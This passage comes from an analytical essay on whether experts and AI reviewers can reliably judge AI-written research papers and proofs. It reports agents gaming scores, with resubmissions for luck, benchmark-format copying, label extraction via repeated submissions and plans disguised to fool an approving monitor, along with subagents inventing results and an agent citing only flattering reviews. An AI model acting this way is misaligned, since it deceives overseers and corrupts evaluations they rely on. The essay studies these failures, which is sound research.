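One question was whether developers can break a language model's persona (its stable patterns of behaviour) into separate traits, then measure and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. The alarm had to go off when the new rows differed from the examples in a way that made predictions less accurate, and stay silent when the difference was harmless. It also had to use something specific to this kind of model.

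The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and start other agents. For each project it had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for graphics processors, and web access. It could also get comments from several AI reviewers. People stepped in three times, to fix a software fault, to add a day to the original five, and to ask for a more readable draft.

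David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. He objected that the agent had picked the five traits by hand and that the results didn't hold when it tried ten. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of that trait, after training the model on text full of such words, so the count could rise without any wider change in behaviour. In a fair comparison, the method also did no better than an existing one, which left him unsure what it was for.

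Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper a 1, the lowest score. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would help. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent recommended a different alarm that did not use the model's internals, but this alarm closely followed published methods. Its AUROC was 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 on real ones, where guessing would score 0.50.

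Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found five failings in both runs. The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs, and dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. They answered criticism with caveats instead of better experiments. They didn't start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its ideas within 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, settled on a paper about negative results. The agents also managed their resources badly, using about 40% or less of their model credit, and they stopped following instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

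Only some of these failings come from the length of the project. An agent is more likely to lose track of an instruction over six days than over an hour, but a badly chosen dataset would also undermine a project that took an afternoon. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults.

They repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own program for coding agents, in case OpenClaw had caused the mistakes. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, but it did find a dataset with a real shift. They report no score from Nguyen for this run.

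### What the graders knew

Neither paper misled its grader about whether to accept it, but this wasn't a hard test. The agent's own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, raised many of the same objections. On TabPFN, it made Nguyen's main complaint, that six failed statistics didn't show that no advantage existed. The experts were better at deciding which faults mattered. The AI reviews mixed serious problems with many minor ones and mostly ended in a "Weak Reject".

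The papers probably also contained few hidden errors. Kirgis and colleagues went through the code and the raw model output and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft. Seven of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting, and Nguyen instead praised the paper's honesty. (Some collaborators did argue that settling so early on a negative result was itself a little like reward hacking.)

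This is a better record than Greenblatt's experience with earlier Claude models would suggest. The newer model may be part of the reason. The researchers had also told the main agent to double-check its subagents and said they would evaluate its paper against a NeurIPS rubric.

Repeated criticism didn't make the papers more convincing either. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and every round ended in a weak rejection. The agent added caveats that made the paper more candid but didn't repair its argument. In the personas paper, Africa found that heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done. These runs show that an agent can revise for a critical reviewer many times without finding a way to fool it. They don't test the effect of training on approval, because nobody trained the model on these reviews.

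The graders' prior knowledge gave them an advantage over ordinary referees that matters a lot for negative results. When an expected effect fails to appear, a reader has to decide whether the effect is absent or the experiment was too weak to find it. Nguyen knew from his own work that the signals the agent tried don't help, so he could accept that part and reject the sweeping conclusion. Africa knew that the misbehaviour the agent was trying to produce is hard to produce, and suspected that small training sets explained the agent's failure.

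Africa may have been wrong to call one of the agent's results significant. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent reported that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. But Africa suspected that the agent's training sets were too small to produce misbehaviour, and if so, their size could also explain the result he praised. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with more data to find out.

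Expertise also couldn't replace access to the work records. Nguyen seems to have worked from the manuscript, since he only presumes that some odd wording came from the agent's code. His expertise helped him recognize a bad argument but gave him little advantage over other referees in noticing an invented number.

The graders weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own answers to the questions, and they were coauthors of the study. Africa remarked, in an aside he wouldn't have put in a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but an agent can answer a question well and still miss the point of someone else's answer. Several members of the core team also openly state that they are known for doubting that AI will soon drive its own rapid improvement. The faults look serious enough that a blind reviewer would probably have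 rejected both papers too, but might have given less severe scores.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a false positive rate. Such graders would reject both about 9% of the time even if they approved 70% of bad agent papers. As in the BMJ trial, a grader who rejected everything would have done equally well, because neither paper was good. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about their AI reviewers, and it also applies to the human graders.

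The study therefore supports little more than the claim that a strong agent with six days and a large budget can produce papers whose faults experts readily see. Kirgis and colleagues also describe it as early evidence that current models can't answer open-ended AI research questions that take weeks. That may be true, but two six-day projects can't establish it.

### Blind review at a workshop

Blind review removes much of the graders' bias, but also most of their special knowledge. Lu and colleagues submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell short. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the top-scoring manuscript if Lu and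 colleagues hadn't withdrawn it, as they had planned from the start.

The workshop's bar was fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have yielded about two acceptances. It also focused on negative results, which the successful paper reported. Lu and colleagues reviewed the manuscripts themselves and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Their opinion fits the reviewers' verdicts, so nothing here suggests that the successful paper fooled anyone.

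The reviewers also had an easier task than they would have had with the system's ordinary output. People had picked the three manuscripts from a larger set, partly by checking that the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. This removed some faults that a reviewer who saw only the paper could easily have missed.

One acceptance would be weak evidence anyway, because conference reviewers disagree so much. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many papers and announce only the successes, although Lu and colleagues disclosed all three of their submissions.

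Lu and colleagues also built an AI reviewer, which they describe as "on par with human reviewers" at predicting conference decisions. Both score 66% on balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a reviewer classifies correctly. But they make opposite mistakes. The human reviewers, measured at NeurIPS, accepted 17% of the papers that should have been rejected by this standard and rejected 52% of those that should have been accepted. The AI reviewer, measured on papers from 2025, wrongly accepted 52% and wrongly rejected 17%.

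Conference decisions are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, and the human and AI figures come from different conferences. Still, a lab that used this reviewer to screen its agents' papers would probably let through much more weak work than human reviewers would, even though the accuracy scores are equal.

### Who judged the 117 papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, collected a much larger set of AI-written papers by having each of three agents write three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code on K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Runs averaged 13 hours for Claude Code, about seven for Codex and four for Kimi Code. They conclude that none of the 117 papers reaches the acceptance bar of a top venue.

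No outside human referees reviewed the papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, scored each manuscript without seeing anything else. The three agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to the code and logs. Two members of the research team also inspected each paper and its files. They mainly checked integrity, such as whether the reported numbers matched the output and whether the cited works existed, and left novelty to the AI reviewers.

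The agents scored almost all the papers below the acceptance threshold. The conclusion that none met it seems to depend on the team's own inspection, which didn't aim to judge overall quality. That conclusion is believable, but it isn't the same as 117 rejections by independent experts.

| Agent | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with too little experimental evidence |
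|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

*Scores are out of 10. The second column of scores subtracts the reported falls from the first.*

Judged on the manuscript alone, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as human submissions to ICLR 2025, which averaged 5.42 when weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. They also beat Codex's papers by about half a point, but that lead shrank to less than a tenth of a point when the files were available. A reader who saw only the manuscripts would have strongly preferred Claude Code's papers, even though they were six times as likely as Codex's to be inconsistent with their own files.

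The research area made a similar difference. When reviewers had only the manuscript, Codex's papers in areas that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, scored 0.61 points higher than its papers in other areas. This advantage disappeared when reviewers had the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write better-looking papers in these well-established fields, but the experiments are harder to run correctly.

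These comparisons are less controlled than the audit by Luo and colleagues, because both the reviewers and the material changed. Reviewing agents with detailed guidelines may simply be harsher than the Stanford tool. Zhang and colleagues also report no scores for human papers reviewed with code and logs. If those scores had fallen as much as the scores for the agents' papers, the agents' papers would still look competitive.

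The Stanford tool doesn't judge human papers very well either. It gives no verdict, so Zhang and colleagues classified each of its reviews as an acceptance or a rejection based on the comments. They counted acceptances for 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected. At those rates, the tool's approval would cut the odds that a paper deserved rejection by only about a third.

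The two agents in the shadow evaluations used the same AI reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts that their other AI reviewers disliked. Both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. An agent that can choose which reviews to mention may report the most flattering one, so a lab should ask to see them all.

### The same ideas before and after the work

To test whether a long project exposes weaknesses, evaluators must judge the same idea at an early stage and again when the work is finished. A low score on the finished work alone shows only that the work was weak. The workshop submissions and the 117 papers lack such a comparison. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) makes this comparison using research proposals.

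In an earlier study, Si and colleagues had found that experts rated proposals from an AI system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, above proposals from human researchers. They then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI proposals and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random proposal from those topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote them up as short papers. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews, spending an average of about 53 minutes on each.

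| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before and after | Human ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, this final difference could be due to chance.

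Among these projects, using the early scores to decide which to fund would have worked hardly better than choosing at random. For overall quality, the correlation between scores before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. The sample is small, so the true correlation for AI ideas could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.3. Disagreement between reviewers also pulls such correlations towards zero.

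Poor execution doesn't seem to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. Reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and thought the researchers had followed the proposals about equally closely. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the central method, and they made about three changes per project in each group. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which made those projects less impressive. When Si and colleagues excluded these six projects, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further.

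Reviewers mostly judged different things before and after the research was carried out. When reading a proposal, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed large improvements. Once the results were in, reviewers could see when a method hardly beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons and unsuitable measures that few had mentioned before.

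This is the clearest evidence among these studies that carrying out research exposes weaknesses that experts missed at first. It also shows that the AI proposals appealed to experts more than the results justified, as one would expect if the model were better at making ideas sound promising than at producing good ones. But Si and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RLHF, so the appeal could have come from something other than RLHF. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, and the results might differ for other kinds of research.

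A proposal also differs from the finished programs that Wen and colleagues used, because its reader has to guess how an experiment will turn out. The fall in scores is therefore good evidence that opinions of a plan predict its results badly, but much weaker evidence that opinions of finished short work would fail to predict opinions of finished long work.

The shadow evaluations contain an informal version of the same comparison. Africa and Nguyen both thought the agent's first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected the resulting papers. A grader who saw only the first day's plans would have thought much better of the agent. In this case the extra days exposed a weakness in the agent rather than in its ideas, because it had abandoned some of them after tests too weak to show whether they worked.

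People did about 4,400 hours of work to expose the weaknesses in the proposals, and they reported the disappointing results. An agent that carries out its own idea also decides what its paper says about the outcome. If the experiment fails and the agent reports this, reviewers will lower their opinion of the idea, as they did here. But if the agent invents a better number, as happened in some of the 117 papers, only someone who reads the project's files will see the weakness.

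## Long research with an answer that can be checked

An agent gains little by inventing a number in its paper if a program outside its control measures the result. In some long AI research, agents now try to improve a score that somebody else calculates. In other projects, they write mathematical proofs, some of which a computer can check. Both kinds of research help separate the effect of a project's length from the effect of its answer being hard to check.

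### Agents that train models against a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe agents at Anthropic that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of behaviour that already had public benchmarks, such as lying under pressure or obeying instructions hidden in a document.

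Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected any method that broke the rules, for example by using benchmark data. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored the result. The agent then began the next round in a fresh session, with notes on what it had tried.

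The score combined three to five benchmarks. If training raised a model's result on a benchmark from *s*<sub>0</sub> to *s*, where 1 is perfect, the method had closed this share of the gap:

*c* = (*s* − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>).

The overall score for *k* benchmarks was the geometric mean, (*c*<sub>1</sub> × … × *c*<sub>*k*</sub>)<sup>1/*k*</sup>, so an agent couldn't do well by improving a single benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would score only 19%, and one that left any benchmark at or below its starting point would score zero.

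| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
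| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

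Chen and colleagues also used tests whose scores the agents weren't trying to improve. One was a benchmark that they didn't name to the agents, who weren't allowed to read its data. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten behaviours. Another test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the trained model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods improved the Petri rating in almost every case. They also worked on larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals (4.5 times for deception).

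The Petri audit is the cleanest of these tests because Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods. Selection matters because each team tried about 150 methods. If 150 methods each answered half the questions correctly on average, and their errors were independent, the best scorer on a 200-question benchmark would typically look about nine percentage points better than it really was.

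None of these results depends on believing what an agent wrote. The agents also had to submit each short paper before seeing any result, with no changes allowed afterwards, so they couldn't invent a prediction to fit the outcome.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents' best method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of work, beat the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their scores and try again, and the agents' figure is the best of many noisy results. People made only one proposal for power seeking and no more than seven for any behaviour. A researcher who could run 150 experiments might also do much better, so the result mainly shows that agents can easily search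 through many methods when a program can score them.

### How the agents gamed the score

After the runs, a monitoring program read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every case the program flagged. They found cheating behind 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the model that approved proposals. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of one that already worked, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

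In the eight disguised plans, agents tried to deceive an evaluator, even though the project was supposed to not depend on anyone's approval. Benchmarks determined the final score, but an agent still needed a reviewer's permission to train, so it had a reason to mislead the reviewer.

The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor found. Some agents were easy to catch because they stated their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and they don't report how often the monitor missed planted cheating. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audit give some protection against missed cases, because a trick that works only on the scored benchmarks shouldn't help much on either.

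An earlier project had taught the researchers how badly a score can fail without such precautions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 experiment on misleading answers.) The score was

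(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

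The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, and they found ways to exploit this. An agent would change its prediction for only one test question and resubmit. If the score rose, the new label was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained with many random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training), kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. On programming problems, they ran the programs to see which worked, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct.

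Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks and learned of them only by running the agents. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

Testing on unfamiliar data didn't expose all the tricks either. The most common answer to a new mathematics problem is also often correct, so a method that relies on this will pass. Such a method does predict the labels, but its success provides no evidence about learning from a weak teacher. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a third dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies for the main experiment because it was harder to game.

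They then tried two of the resulting methods on other data. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, but the other failed on programming. When they used a method that had scored 0.78 to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own production system, it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it poorly, but someone who knew only the original score would have expected a much larger improvement.

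### What the score leaves unmeasured

The follow-up project fixed several of these weaknesses, though someone still had to decide what to measure. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract labels, and they had to improve several benchmarks at once.

A good result on a hidden benchmark can be misleading. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues had a team improve resistance to prompt injection on just one benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the result worse on the other. If the researchers had relied on the hidden benchmark alone, they would have approved a method that works against some attacks but not others.

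Some results also look weaker in the Petri audit. The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks. In three-turn audits, rated from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst), it improved the model's rating from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the possible improvement. For prompt injection, the rating went from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the possible improvement, which is much closer to the benchmark score of 79%. In the audit, methods from the middle of the rankings did almost as well as the winners, and slightly better on deception. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two behaviours and don't know whether audit ratings really stop improving beyond the middle of the rankings. But half of a team's effort may have gone into raising its benchmark score without making the model any safer.

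Training can also damage abilities that nobody checks closely. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But with the number of questions they used, a model could lose 11 to 13 points on one of these tests and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The paper's abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", but its appendix explains that the check only rules out a collapse. The summary in the web version by Chen and colleagues says "largely preserving". All these numbers are public and probably right, but someone who read only the abstract would overestimate how well the methods preserve general capability.

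In a longer experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve a 32-billion-parameter model's Petri ratings for ten kinds of behaviour at once. Their highest-scoring version scored 48 out of 100, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often. The best version that passed all the checks scored 22. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed the one for refusing harmless requests. The researchers had added that check beforehand because they expected refusing more to be the easiest way to look safe. Without it, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with more than twice the safety score.

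These projects are also unusual for long work, because the 48 hours consisted of about 150 experiments per behaviour, each with half an hour of training and its own score. If an agent made a mistake in one experiment, that method scored badly and the agents moved on. In a three-week project where everything depends on a dataset built in the first two days, a reviewer has no such series of independent results. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only in work lasting days, because each test of a fix would also take days. A long mathematical proof is much more like the three-week project, because a single wrong step can ruin everything after it.

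### Proofs that people have to read

A written proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A mathematician with a complete proof can check every step without the author's files, unlike the referee of an experimental paper, who can't see discarded runs. She also doesn't need to know how many earlier attempts failed, because they don't make a correct proof any weaker. She does need time and enough expertise to notice a step that doesn't follow.

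In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) checked GPT-5's proofs for five simple, unsolved conjectures in combinatorial optimization, the study of how to choose the best of many possible combinations. They gave the model one or two related papers for each problem but not the conjecture itself. Its solutions to the three easier problems were nearly correct. It failed on a fourth, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth, it proposed the algorithm the researchers had in mind, but its analysis of the algorithm was wrong.

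That last answer could easily mislead a hurried reader. An expert who recognized her own idea in it might reasonably expect the rest to be right, and would have to work through the analysis to find the error. A reviewer could also reject a valid solution by marking it against a false conjecture. On one of the easier problems, GPT-5 derived a different result from the one Feldman and Karbasi expected, and when they checked it, they found that their conjecture was false.

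First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Anyone could submit answers to the first batch of ten problems, in February 2026, and nobody graded them formally. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI at first claimed that an unreleased model had solved six of the ten, then withdrew one. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that, after feedback from experts, the company believes at least five of its proofs have a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had trouble telling which of the ten proofs were right, even though it has strong mathematicians and good reason to avoid embarrassment.

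Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the second batch more formally. In *First Proof Second Batch*, they ran four systems themselves, giving each up to 24 hours for ten new problems. Two or three specialists from a group of 30 judged each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. One solution used a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one geometry problem.

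The referees repeatedly saw solutions that covered routine steps in meticulous detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones. Some justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result they needed. A model trained to win approval might learn to write like this, because the detail makes a proof look careful. But a model that can't do the hard step would write much the same text without such training, as would many students. Abouzaid and colleagues didn't compare models before and after training, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

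The specialists did notice the gaps, which is encouraging for expert review of proofs. But their false positive rate can't be measured, because their verdicts were used as the correct answers. The review also took a lot of expert time. The 30 referees met for two days to judge 39 solutions, none longer than 12 pages.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include claimed solutions to several famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI says that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, and the panel of mathematicians it consulted has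 not endorsed the results. Refereeing all the manuscripts at the rate of the First Proof meeting would take more than 18 such meetings, even if none were longer than the First Proof solutions.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one manuscript. OpenAI withdrew that manuscript a day after its release, along with two others that used a construction from it. OpenAI also revised another 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

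Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they include only problems that somebody found and corrected in the first days, so the real error rate could be much higher. Mathematics does have the advantage that anyone with the right expertise could find such an error from the published text. The three withdrawals are also a small example of the shared mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

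Readers can't find errors in a proof that they can't follow. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua (2026) summarizes an article by Melissa Lee, who describes a senior colleague who tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the more prominent results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That answer is hard to interpret because a model may reject a claim just because it sounds too good to be true.

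Very hard problems make review more difficult because a model gets more of them wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 of every 100 problems wrong, and its developer's filter passes every correct proof but only 1% of the wrong ones. About 8% of the proofs that pass will be wrong. If the model got only 40 of every 100 wrong, less than 1% of the passing proofs would be wrong. A check that is good enough for ordinary problems can therefore let through many errors when a model attempts thousands of problems that people have failed to solve for decades.

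### What a formal check guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. Each step has to follow from the axioms, the stated assumptions or something already proved, and a small core program rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check doesn't depend on how well a step is written or whether most mathematicians would believe it. If someone writes "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean accepts the gap for now but reports it.

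OpenAI released Lean versions of many of its proofs. Lean should almost never accept a proof that contains a logical error, no matter how long the proof is or how many failed attempts preceded it. A complete Lean proof of the same argument would have exposed the sign error that led to the three withdrawals. Formal checking can also be faster than human review. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Mint reports that the model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 on formalisation and verification.

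People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim. A small mistake in a definition can make a hard theorem easy to prove. In Lean, the natural numbers start at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 unless the author specifies a different kind of number. Any claim about all natural numbers less than zero is true, because there are none. Lean will correctly accept a proof of such a theorem.

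The fluid equations provide a more serious example. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI's model claims to prove that a flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. Consider a flow with velocity *u* and pressure *p* given by

*u* = (*x*, −*y*, 0) / (1 − *t*),  *p* = −*x*² / (1 − *t*)².

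This flow satisfies the equations and becomes infinite at time *t* = 1, as a student could check in a few lines. But it doesn't solve the official problem, which excludes flows with infinite energy. This one has infinite energy from the start because the fluid moves faster with distance from the centre. If the formal statement left out the finite-energy condition, Lean would accept those few lines as a proof that a singularity can form. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made this particular mistake, but Lean can't detect omissions of this kind, so a reader has to look for them.

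This is still far less work than reading the whole proof. A reviewer needs to understand the final statement and the definitions behind it, which may take a page or two even if the proof takes hundreds, so a longer proof needn't make her job harder. In advanced fields, however, the definitions can be difficult, and only a few people may know them well enough to notice a mistake.

Researchers can reduce the risk by fixing the formal statement before a model starts work. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, using formal statements that another team had already published. It estimates that the best current models would settle about 216 of the conjectures with a budget of $200 each. A model can't replace a conjecture with an easier one. But software translated the conjectures into formal statements, so some statements may differ from the originals,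 and a few may be easy for that reason.

A formal check also doesn't show that a result is new or who deserves credit for it. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in a set that OpenAI released in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The newsletter writer mvidmar points out that Lean had verified every step of those proofs but could not check whether someone else had already written the argument. First Proof's referees found that several solutions to one problem borrowed phrases and even labels from a paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, without citing the paper.

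### Claims that no score or proof can settle

In long research, a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's approval can remove much of the danger seen in the short-task experiments. Persuasive writing can't raise an agent's benchmark score or make Lean accept a false step. If the agent cheats, a test on new data or a reading of the records has a decent chance of exposing it, even in a long project.

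But the protection covers only the claim that somebody tested, and research papers usually claim more. The agents' best method against deception, "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", trains a model on pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true. According to the agent's paper, this makes the model respond to truth instead of to the presence of added text. Chen and colleagues repeat this explanation when they compare the method with a human proposal. The explanation may be right, but the true and false statements came from short lists of facts about things like capitals and currencies, so the model might have learned something narrower. The benchmark results show that the method helped, but they would be the same if the explanation were wrong.

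A wrong explanation matters most when people use it to predict how a model will behave in new situations. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65% of the gap in Petri ratings, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues don't claim that one model can now make its successor safe to use. They measured ten known kinds of behaviour, and the early version had already received some alignment training. They also warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that their results may not extend to research where human judgement is the only check.

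We don't know how often reviewers would accept a mistaken conclusion of that kind. In the training projects, nobody asked reviewers whether the agents' explanations were right. First Proof did use human reviewers, but they mainly judged whether a proof was correct, which specialists can usually settle by close reading. A referee could confirm ten improved ratings for a new model and still have no comparable way to settle whether they show that the model is safe.
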